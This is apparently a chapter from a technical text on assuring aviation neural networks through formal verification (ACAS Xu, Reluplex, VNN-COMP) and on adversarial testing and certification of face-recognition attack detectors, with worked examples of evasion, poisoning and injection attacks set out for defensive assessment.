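According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), ACAS Xu, the drone system that inspired HorizontalCAS, has a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is too large for older avionics. Researchers replaced the table with 45 prototype networks that need less than 3 MB in total. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine times until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has 300 neurons in six hidden layers and gives each of five advisories a score. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score, unlike HorizontalCAS.

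A reviewer could in principle check every entry in a table. A network also gives advice for all the values between the entries, and no amount of testing covers those. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote down ten properties that the networks should have and built a program, Reluplex, to prove or refute them. In words, property 3 is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. As inequalities, the region is:

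- distance to the intruder: 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet;
- bearing of the intruder: −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians, about 3.4 degrees to either side;
- relative heading: 3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ π radians, or nearly head-on;
- speeds: at least 980 feet per second for the drone and 960 for the intruder.

The solver looks for a violation, so it receives the opposite of the desired result. "Clear of conflict" (COC) wins if its score is no higher than those of the weak and strong turns to the left and right:

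y_COC ≤ y_WL, y_COC ≤ y_WR, y_COC ≤ y_SL and y_COC ≤ y_SR.

If no input in the region satisfies all four inequalities, the property holds.

### Turning a network into linear cases

Each hidden neuron is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z), where z is the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The neuron is active if z ≥ 0, when it outputs z, and inactive if z ≤ 0, when it outputs 0. Both cases are linear, so once the solver has fixed the case for every neuron, the network is a set of linear equations, and linear programming can determine whether any input satisfies them together with the inequalities.

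Two neurons are enough to show the method. Let the input x lie between −1 and 1, and let

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂.

The claim is that y always stays below 1.2, so the solver looks for an x with y ≥ 1.2.

| h₁ | h₂ | Consequence | Can y reach 1.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | x ≥ 0 and y = x | No, because x ≤ 1 |
| Inactive | Active | x ≤ 0 and y = −x | No, because −x ≤ 1 |
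| Active | Active | x = 0 and y = 0 | No |
| Inactive | Inactive | x = 0 and y = 0 | No |

All four cases fail, which proves the claim for infinitely many inputs. If the claim had been that y stays below 0.5, the top row would have given a counterexample, x = 0.5.

With 300 neurons there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to list. Katz and colleagues show that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case. Reluplex avoids checking most of the combinations by extending the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming. It temporarily allows a neuron's values to violate the max(0, z) rule and corrects them later.

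Suppose Reluplex searches for y ≥ 0.5 with x between 0 and 1. It starts with every value at 0 and raises y to 0.5. To make the sum right, it sets the output of h₁ to 0.5. The input of h₁ is still 0, which breaks the rule, so Reluplex raises that input to 0.5, and x with it. The input of h₂ is now −0.5 and its output is 0, as it should be. Reluplex has found a counterexample without dividing the problem into cases. (The paper uses this network as its own example and describes the output as always identical to the input. By its equations the output is the absolute value of the input, which makes no difference between 0 and 1.)

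Reluplex splits a neuron into its two cases only after repairing it five times. It also keeps narrowing the possible range of every value. For example, if x is at least 0.2, h₁ must be active and h₂ must be inactive, so neither needs splitting. On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex often needed to split only about 10% of the neurons.

### What Reluplex proved and refuted in 2017

| Property | Claim | Networks | Result | Total time |
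|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 4.6 days |
| 2 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly than the drone: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 hours |
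| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 2.1 days |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
| 9 | Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
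| 10 | Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

Of 171 combinations of network and property, Reluplex proved the property in 130, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time on five. The listed times add up to about ten days. On eight simpler queries with a limit of four hours each, the best general-purpose solver solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds.

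A refutation can mean that either the network or the requirement is wrong. Katz and colleagues report that the violations of property 2 were acceptable, because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advisory even when the intruder is far away. In the terms of the first section, verification had exposed a validation problem. The counterexample to property 8 was a real error. The network disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain it.

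The team also did the perturbation test by proof, checking for five encounters whether any input change up to a given size could alter the advisory. In three encounters, no change of up to 0.1 could alter it. In the other two, some change of up to 0.05 altered it, but no change of up to 0.025 could. Proofs for larger changes took much longer. For one encounter, the time rose from 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 to four hours for changes of up to 0.1. The paper doesn't convert these sizes into feet or degrees, so an assessor could not compare them directly with sensor errors.

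### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Newer tools have replaced Reluplex. Researchers compare them every year in a competition called VNN-COMP, which tests them on the same networks and properties, using hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and eleven submitted tools in 2026.

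The 2026 competition included 186 ACAS Xu cases, more than in 2017 because the organisers apply properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per case, proving 139 and refuting 47. The first 45 cases in the results appear to be property 1, which took Reluplex almost three hours per network on average. PyRAT took one to three seconds for each, partly because of better hardware.

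The leading tools combine bounds with splitting, a technique called branch and bound. In the two-neuron example, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is too loose to prove y < 1.2 because it doesn't account for both neurons depending on the same x. If the tool splits the inputs at x = 0, one neuron outputs 0 in each half, so y is at most 1, which completes the proof. Graphics processors can calculate such bounds for thousands of pieces at once.

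The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. It proved all 18 cases for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network has, but each of those cases covers only small changes to a single image. Some much smaller networks remain difficult to verify. The best tool solved 38 of 60 cases that the proposer chose to be challenging. No tool proved any of the 45 cases about traffic signs, though α,β-CROWN refuted 36 of them.

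### Wrong answers from verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program and can give wrong answers. In the 2026 main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, and its author attributes the invalid counterexamples to a late bug. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. PyRAT and Vibecheck gave none. Vibecheck came second overall, although its developers built it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

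Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but most proofs have no comparable check. The organisers treat a proof as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. On a set of 200 cases for vision transformers, a type of image classifier, the tool ACT reported 200 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 123. The designers of that set had removed most cases with counterexamples and warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other sets. It may have a better method for vision transformers, but its score on this set is not enough to establish that.

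In conventional aviation software, engineers who replace a manual check with a tool may have to qualify the tool under a separate standard, DO-330. NASA's *Formal Assurance Certifiable Tooling Strategy Final Report* describes a two-year project on qualifying formal-methods tools, which examined their theoretical soundness and simulated the qualification of two real tool sets. A neural network verifier that changes before every annual competition would be difficult to qualify this way.

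Another remedy is a proof certificate, a record of the argument that a much simpler program can check. For the two-neuron example, the certificate would record the split at x = 0 and a contradiction for each half. When x ≥ 0, y = x, so x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.2 give 1.2 ≤ 1, which is false. Engineers would then need to trust the checker but not the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes verifying a mature verifier directly as nearly infeasible, and reports a first checker that is itself certified.

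Certificates have two practical problems, rounding and size. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the verifier Marabou's built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic. Researchers have therefore written another checker in the proof language Imandra. Certificates also grow with the number of splits, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) says this number could be exponential in the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) proposes leaving out steps that the final contradiction does not need. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) present a verifier that writes certificates in a standard format for an independent checker, and say that only a handful of verifiers produce proofs. VNN-COMP's organisers want to require proofs eventually.

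### Proofs over real numbers, computers with rounding

Most verifiers model a network's calculations using exact real numbers. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A network adds thousands of terms, and different software libraries add them in different orders.

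Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to break verified claims about image classifiers. They darkened an image until it only just passed the verifier's check that no small change could alter its classification. They had the verifier find the allowed change that came closest to altering it, then added random changes of about two ten-millionths to the pixels until rounding errors changed the classification. They tried 64 images on each of five implementations of the same arithmetic and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The success rate depended heavily on the implementation: 32 out of 64 for a fast but less accurate algorithm on a graphics processor, and 8 out of 64 for matrix multiplication on the same processor.

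The practical risk from this seems small for a collision-avoidance network, because the method needs inputs that lie almost exactly on a decision boundary, and sensor readings will rarely do so unless someone chooses them. A dishonest supplier is more worrying, because a network can be built to behave differently in use than in the proof. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built such networks, which detect the order and precision of the arithmetic. All the verifiers tested were vulnerable.

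Jia and Rinard discuss several remedies:

- **Directed rounding.** The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the range always contains the true value. The result holds only for implementations whose rounding errors the verifier has taken into account.
- **Exact arithmetic.** The verifier calculates with fractions. The proof then applies only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, which the authors had not found in any deep-learning library.
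- **Quantised networks.** The developer restricts weights and intermediate values to fixed steps, so that rounding can remove any small discrepancy between the verifier and the deployed network.

They reject the simpler idea of proving a slightly stronger property and relying on the margin to cover rounding errors, because a verifier that ignores rounding puts no bound on its own error. Szász and colleagues add that guarantees for the deployed network take considerably more computation. Avionics has an advantage because certification already fixes the processor, compiler and libraries, so a verifier needs to model only that combination.

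VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 for similar reasons. A counterexample now counts as fully valid only if it violates the property with no tolerance when the organisers run the network on their reference software. If it violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still receives its points, but so does a tool that reported a proof for the same case. The competition can therefore reward two contradictory answers, whereas an aviation authority would have to decide which one applies to the aircraft.

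### Small regions and missing manoeuvres

Even a flawless proof covers only the stated property in the stated region. The region for Property 3 makes up only about one forty-millionth of the full range of distances, angles and speeds. It still matters because it is dangerous, but the aircraft in it are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. A strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move the drone about 20 feet sideways in that time. If the two are at the same altitude, a near collision will follow whatever the network advises. The proof rules out an absurd answer in this region, but it does not show that the network gave a useful warning earlier.

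A refutation also doesn't show how many violations there are, because a verifier stops at one counterexample. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) estimates that number. With inputs rounded to three decimal places, it counts at least 23,547 violations of property 2 for one ACAS Xu network.

To find out whether the advice prevents collisions, engineers have to analyse the network and the aircraft together, which they call closed-loop verification. They divide the possible encounters into small cells and use a verifier to find every advisory the network could give in each. They then use the equations of flight to calculate which cells the aircraft could reach before the next advisory, and repeat the process until the encounter ends. If none of the reachable cells contains a near collision, the system is safe under the assumptions about flight.

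Julian and Kochenderfer verified both VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS in this way. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the early ACAS Xu networks by rounding their inputs to a grid and tracing encounters backwards from collisions. They found the system unsafe even with perfect sensors, ideal manoeuvres, immediate compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies straight. Reluplex had proved most of its properties for this family of networks, but those properties were not enough to keep the aircraft apart.

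Conventional software can have the same weakness if its requirements are wrong, but its requirements are supposed to describe everything it does. Collins Aerospace (2019) told engineers that formal methods could replace some but not all testing, and might satisfy certification objectives under DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C. Ten properties of a network describe only a small part of its behaviour, so proving them can replace much less testing.

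### Checking the deployed model

Converting a network to run on the aircraft's computer can change its outputs, so the W-shaped process includes a second verification. To avoid installing the wrong version, engineers record the final file's cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and compare it at installation. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. This check corresponds to version control in conventional software.

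A matching hash shows that the weights are the same, but not that the computer uses them in the same way. Jia and Rinard's five implementations had identical weights. Engineers therefore also run a set of stored encounters on the aircraft's computer and compare the scores with those from the evaluation. If no score differs by more than e, the advisory cannot change where the best score leads the next by more than 2e. With e = 0.01, a lead of 0.05 is large enough to rule out a change, but a lead of 0.015 needs further checking. However, e is measured only on the stored encounters, and the differences may be larger on others.

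DO-178C likewise expects tests on the target computer or something close to it. A proof about the original network does not automatically hold after its weights are rounded, so it is best to repeat the proofs on the rounded version.

### What ForMuLA and MLEAP contributed

EASA and Collins Aerospace worked together on formal methods in the ForMuLA project, which reported in April 2023. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* covers machine learning in general, with an emphasis on neural networks. The test case was a network that estimates how much longer an aircraft component will last, so that airlines can replace it when needed rather than at fixed intervals. Collins says the project proposed formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" with key certification objectives, and that EASA validated these.

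Collins also gave VNN-COMP three networks for this task, with up to 262,000 parameters, and three types of property. Ladner and colleagues describe them:

- Robustness means that the estimate stays stable when between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity means that the estimate moves in the right direction when a reading shifts by 5% to 20%. More vibration, for instance, should not lengthen the predicted life.
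- "If-then" properties require the estimate to stay within an expected range when the inputs are in given ranges.

In 2026 seven tools solved all 62 cases, proving the property in 45 and refuting it in 17. So verifiers can handle realistic aviation networks of this size, at least for properties near a recorded data point. The refutations need interpretation, since a 40% error in 16 readings may be more than any real sensor would produce.

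Numalis' *MLEAP project* (2024) describes how the larger of the two projects divided the work. The French testing laboratory LNE worked on whether data are representative, Airbus Protect on generalisation, and Numalis, which makes AI validation software, on robustness. The robustness work drew on ForMuLA. EASA says the consortium assessed methods and tools on complex aviation use cases and recommended a development pipeline that puts the W-shaped process into practice. The agency used early findings in the second issue of its concept paper and is using its *MLEAP final report* (2024) in rulemaking.

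A short calculation shows why generalisation needed a task of its own. Ideally, engineers would prove from the training data alone that a network's error rate on new data is at most one percentage point higher. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters. If each takes 32 bits, there are M = 2^416,000 possible networks, and the guarantee has to hold for whichever one the training produces. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all of them at once, requires

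n ≥ ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²)

independent training examples. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1.4 billion. For a single finished network and held-out data, M is 1 and the answer is 18,445. More refined theories lower the larger figure, but held-out testing remains much the cheaper way to estimate an error rate.

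## Adversarial testing of face recognition

Adversarial testing uses inputs that someone has chosen to make a model fail, whereas tests on held-out data estimate how often it fails on inputs that arrive by chance. Banks and government agencies need adversarial tests because many let people prove their identity with a selfie taken at home. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) reports that the American identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the checks it ran for state employment agencies in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or used deepfakes and pictures of others to try to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. Laboratories already test face recognition against some of these attacks under an international standard, much as they test other products.

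### The four threats

NIST, the US standards agency, published the work by Vassilev and colleagues as a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. They sort attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's aim, the attacker's access and the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker can only send it inputs and look at the answers. The threats that DNV tests for fit into this scheme as follows (the last column is what a tester would normally report):

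| Threat | Attacker's aim | Access needed | Tester reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A wrong answer for a chosen input, such as acceptance as someone else | Control of the input, plus knowledge of the model or the ability to query it | Share of attacks that succeed within a stated limit on the change and on the number of queries |
| Poisoning | A model that has learned something false or a hidden trigger | Control of some training data, of the model or of the training code | Success rate with the trigger, accuracy without it, and number of poisoned examples needed |
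| Extraction | A copy of the model | Queries | Number of queries, and how often the copy agrees with the original |
| Inference | Facts about the training data, such as whether it included a certain person | Queries | Share of training records identified at a low rate of false positives |

### Evasion: finding the smallest harmful change

Write x for an image, f(x) for the model's answer and δ for a change to the image. An attacker who wants the answer t has to solve a constrained optimisation problem:

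minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) = t,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and the altered pixels must stay within the permitted range. A tester often turns the problem round, fixes a largest permitted size ε and looks for the change within it that does the most damage.

For a linear classifier this can be done by hand. Suppose a detector of fake faces has three inputs between 0 and 1, calculates the score

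s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 1

and rejects the image as fake if s is above 0. The fake (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) scores 0.8, so the detector rejects it. If the attacker may change each input by at most ε, the best plan is to lower x₁ and x₃ by ε and raise x₂ by ε. This lowers the score by (2 + 1 + 2)ε = 5ε, so the attack succeeds at ε = 0.16, with the inputs (0.44, 0.56, 0.34). No smaller ε would do.

More inputs make the attacker's task easier. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and the score is again 0.8. The attacker's best change lowers the score by 100ε, so ε = 0.008 is enough. That is about two of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image, which nobody would notice. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only 0.008, a hundredth of what the attacker needs, because most of its effects cancel out. A model can therefore pass a noise test like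 those in the previous section and still fail against a deliberate change of the same size.

Neural networks are not linear, but attackers can work towards an input that fools them in many small steps. According to Vassilev and colleagues, even black-box attackers usually need fewer than 1,000 queries with recent techniques. Researchers have printed patterned spectacle frames that made a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else.

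Actual criminals seem to use simpler methods. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none appeared to have used optimisation. A test programme limited to computed pixel changes would miss such attacks.

### Poisoning, extraction and inference

In 2017 researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then gave any image with the patch the label they had chosen. Others later poisoned face recognition systems using sunglasses and earrings as triggers. Suppose an attacker adds training photographs of various people in one unusual pair of sunglasses, all labelled as an employee called Anna. The finished model might recognise everyone correctly without the sunglasses but identify 97 of 100 strangers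 as Anna when they wear them. A held-out test would not reveal this, because its images don't contain these sunglasses.

Poisoning is difficult in practice because it requires some influence over training. The best-known case is Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Microsoft withdrew it in less than 24 hours. The other documented cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe, a spam filter and a malware classifier, also involved systems that kept learning from new data.

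Extraction is easy for simple models. The three-input detector has four unknown numbers, so an attacker who sees exact scores can calculate them from four queries. An attacker can't recover a neural network's exact parameters this way, because different parameters can produce identical answers. Even making a copy that always gives the same answers takes too much computation in general. But an attacker may not need such a copy, because evasion attacks developed on an approximate one often work on the original too. Extraction can therefore give a black-box attacker much of what a white-box attacker has. Limiting the number of queries helps, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that well-resourced attackers can get round the limits.

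In membership inference, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. Models tend to have a lower loss on examples they were trained on, so a low loss suggests that the person was included. Suppose a model was trained on data from 10,000 people out of a million, and an attack identifies 90% of them but also wrongly names 10% of the others. It names 9,000 people correctly and 99,000 wrongly, so only 8% of the people it names were in the training data. An attack that identifies just 5% of the 10,000, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, is right about 34% of the people it names. Testers should therefore report results at a low false-positive rate.

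Differential privacy limits what such attacks can achieve by adding a controlled amount of randomness to training. In its basic form, including one person's record can make any given output at most e^ε times as likely. (This ε is unrelated to the size of an image change.) The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 data, which allows a factor of about 330 million, too large to guarantee much protection. Actual leakage may be much lower than this worst case, and Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring it by attacking the system. Differential privacy protects only the training data, so it doesn't prevent extraction.

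### Photographs, masks and screens

Under the ISO/IEC 30107 standards, a presentation attack is the use of an object or a human feature in front of a sensor to interfere with the system's policy. The object is called the attack instrument, and instruments of the same kind, such as photographs printed on matt paper, are called a species. Attackers may want the system to accept them as another person (impersonation) or to fail to recognise them, for example at the entrance to a casino that has banned them. Biometrics testers call the second aim "evasion", a narrower use of the word than the one above.

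A detector gives each image a score for how much it looks like an attack and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold T. ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines two error rates for it:

APCER(T) = attacks that score below T / all attacks of that species

BPCER(T) = genuine faces that score T or more / all genuine faces

The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) measures security, and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) measures inconvenience to genuine users. Raising the threshold lowers BPCER and raises APCER, so either figure is of little use without the other.

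### NIST's test of 82 detectors

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) describes NIST's early 2023 test of 82 algorithms for detecting attacks on face recognition. The algorithms came from 45 developers, who could each submit up to two. NIST ran them on its own computers with about 20,000 images and videos of attacks in nine categories and about 21,000 of genuine faces. The developers had no access to any of this material. All the attack methods were public knowledge, but NIST did not announce which ones it would use. Afterwards it named only the methods that several developers could detect well.

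For impersonation, NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that it rejected 1% of genuine faces, or about 212 out of 21,218. The table shows the share of attacks missed at this threshold. The last column gives results for one algorithm, idrnd-001, on all the species, with counts calculated from its rounded rates.

| Attack | Images | Best algorithm | Tenth-best | idrnd-001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph or screen, edges and hands visible | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% | 0% (0 missed) |
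| The same, zoomed in to hide edges and hands | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% | 0.5% (7) |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 6% | 2% (4) |
| Type 1 (not named) | 1,119 | 7% | 47% | 10% (112) |
| Type 4 (not named) | 619 | 13% | 59% | 42% (260) |
| Type 7 (not named) | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% | 42% (1,921) |

The algorithm idrnd-001 would have had an APCER of 25% if NIST had pooled all 9,352 attacks, but 0.25% if it had pooled only those using photographs and screens. Because an overall rate depends mainly on the mix of attacks, APCER is calculated under the standard for each species, or type, of attack.

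Error rates rose for all the algorithms on the zoomed images, where the edges of the photograph and the attacker's hands were out of view. Some detectors had probably learned to rely on the edges and hands instead of the surface of the face, like the runway detector that relies on mown grass. An attacker could exploit this by holding the photograph closer to the camera.

NIST reports the best result for silicone masks as an error of "0 ± 0". It calculated the margins by repeatedly resampling the observed scores, which always gives a margin of zero when those scores contain no errors. By the 3/p rule, detecting all 207 attacks is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 1.4%, or higher if the images show only a few different masks.

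Results also depended on the task. One algorithm, cyberlink-002, missed 1% of the silicone masks when the task was to detect impersonation and 60% of the same images when the task was to detect people hiding their identity. Stricter thresholds also reject more genuine faces. To miss no more than 1% of type 4 attacks, even the best algorithm had to reject 20% of genuine faces.

NIST tested only software that judges finished images. Products that use infrared light or ask the user to turn their head may do better. A newer test for the US Department of Homeland Security covered both active and passive products and again found large differences between them. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, presentation attack detection is far less effective than face matching.

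### Laboratories and pass marks

NIST ranks algorithms but does not certify them. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops standards for logging in without passwords, runs a certification scheme. Under the alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025), accredited laboratories test products and FIDO certifies those that meet the requirements. One programme covers biometric sensors in login devices, and another face verification for remote identity checks.

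FIDO groups attack instruments into levels by the effort they take, with level A the easiest. A photograph on a telephone screen takes minutes to prepare, whereas a good silicone mask takes time, money and skill. According to the revision history in the FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.0* (2024), deepfake videos are now among the attacks at levels A and B.

The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.0.1* (2024) limits the number of attempts and the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR). IAPAR applies to the complete system, so a fake face counts as a success only if the detector classifies it as a live person and the matcher matches it to the victim. If the detector lets through 20% of masks and the matcher accepts half of those, IAPAR is 10%.

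A test also needs enough trials to show whether a product meets the pass mark. Suppose a scheme allows an IAPAR of 10% for each species, and 3 of 50 attempts with a paper mask succeed. The product passes with a measured rate of 6%, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as 15%. Either rate would be alarming for a bank if a thief could make unlimited attempts.

### Fake video that bypasses the camera

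ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers presentation attacks, which take place in front of the sensor. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds the software an image or video as if it came from the camera. A deepfake video played on a screen held up to the camera is a presentation attack, but the same video is an injection attack if software passes it off as the camera's output. NIST left injection attacks out of its 2023 test, although Ngan and colleagues call them a particular concern on personal devices, whose software may not be able to tell a virtual camera from a real one.

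Better detection of presentation attacks has made injection attacks a bigger problem. Good detectors easily recognise a screen, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera, according to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*. Injected video has no screen edges or reflections to detect. An attacker who has found a way to inject data can also automate the process, whereas a person with a mask can attack only one camera at a time.

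Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved Ingenium spotlights biometric injection attacks and IAD assurance* divides a full defence against injection attacks into two parts. The first blocks the method, the route by which the data enter, and is ordinary cybersecurity. The second recognises the instrument, the fake image itself, which is a task for machine learning.

*Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099) is the first standard for testing the detection of injection attacks. CEN, the European standards body, approved it for provisional use as a technical specification in October 2024. It is initially valid for three years. CEN planned to ask its members after two years, so about now, whether it should become a full European Standard.

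The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456, is at an earlier stage. ISO's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025) dates the first working draft to April 2025, and ISO still lists the standard as a working draft. The test laboratory iBeta expects publication in 2027, according to *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a post it sponsored on Biometric Update.

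Some buyers and regulators already have requirements for injection attack detection. The European standard ETSI EN 119 461 on identity checks requires tests of it, as Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports. *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026) reports that qualified trust service providers, the companies that EU countries approve to provide electronic signatures and similar services, have until the end of 2026 to complete their tests. In the United States, NIST's guidelines for federal identity systems now include a requirement too.

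Products are starting to pass tests of injection attack detection. *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* (Burt, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by the laboratory BixeLab that Idemia's detector had blocked every attack the laboratory tried. Results for injection attacks are harder to express as an error rate than results for masks. Whether a mask works can vary with the light and the angle, so it makes sense to count successes. An injection route that works once will probably work every time until the developer closes it, so the result depends on whether the testers find a route, which in turn depends on their skill and the time they have. Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* reports that ISO has set up a joint working group of its biometrics and cybersecurity committees because injection attacks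 involve both fields.

### Attackers who adapt

A pass shows that a product resisted the attacks the laboratory tried. Real attackers will look for others, and past research on defences suggests they will often find them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a recurring pattern: researchers publish a defence and test it against weak attacks, and it fails once somebody designs a stronger attack for it. One team bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another bypassed 13 published defences. The second team advises researchers to test every new defence with attacks designed for it, not only with well-known ones.

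This is a strong objection to any general claim that a face recognition system is "secure against spoofing". It also applies to NIST's results, because NIST used publicly known attacks and did not tailor them to individual algorithms. The three common replies vary in value for face recognition.

### Certified robustness

The smallest change that fooled the three-input detector was 0.16, which guarantees that no attack using smaller changes can succeed. Certified robustness means proving such a limit for a practical model. The verifiers in the previous section can do this for small networks, and randomised smoothing is an option for large ones.

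The system makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most frequent answer. Suppose the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation of σ, and the leading answer wins a share p of the votes, with p above one half. Then no change can alter the answer if its size is less than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and size means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. (In practice the system estimates p from a limited number of copies and has to allow for the sampling error.)

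In an image of 10,000 pixels, a change of size 0.32, the certified limit, could alter every pixel by 0.0032, which is less than one brightness step. Printed spectacle frames that alter 500 pixels by 0.5 each make a change of about 11, roughly 35 times the limit, and a mask changes the image far more. To certify the model against the frames with the same p, the noise level σ would have to be almost 9 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which would completely obscure the face.

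This is an extreme case of a general trade-off, in which more noise allows a larger guarantee but makes the model less accurate. The method usually certifies only some of the test images. The guarantee is only that the answer will not change, so it also covers wrong answers. Adversarial training, in which developers add successful attacks with correct labels to the training data, also tends to reduce accuracy and gives no guarantee.

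Certificates are more promising against poisoning. A developer can divide the training data into 100 separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. If 70 vote for Anna and 30 for Ben, an attacker who adds one image affects only one part, so at most one vote moves from Anna to Ben. Fewer than 20 added images cannot change the result, whatever they show. The drawback is that each model learns from only 1% of the data.

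### Attack budgets and retesting

A more practical reply is to replace the untestable claim that nobody can fool the system with a limited one, such as that an attacker with two weeks, standard equipment and five attempts will succeed less than 5% of the time. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%. Without a limit on attempts, that chance reaches 50% after 69. FIDO's limits on attempts are therefore as important as the detector's accuracy.

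Laboratories that test against CEN/TS 18099 give each attack points for the time, expertise and other resources it needs. According to iBeta's David Yambay, level 2 covers attacks with up to about 39 points, and level 3 those with up to about 49. For example, an attack that scores 45 because it takes an expert belongs to level 3, so a product can pass level 2 without resisting it. If someone then publishes a tool that lets beginners carry out the attack, its score might fall to 38, which would move it into level 2. The product's existing pass would then no longer cover all the attacks at that level.

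A pass needs a date because attacks can become cheaper, and laboratories need to retest when they do, as well as when the product changes. FIDO reviews its requirements periodically and has, for example, added deepfake videos to them. The stated attack budget should also include what the testers knew about the detector. The history of broken defences suggests that testers should have full details of its design and time to develop attacks for it. A black-box test, which withholds those details, is cheaper, but it assumes that the design will stay secret.

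Testing with fixed budgets and retesting regularly seems the best available basis for certifying face recognition. However, this leaves systems untested against new attacks until the next test, and certificates of robustness to small pixel changes do not solve that problem.

### Faults and opponents

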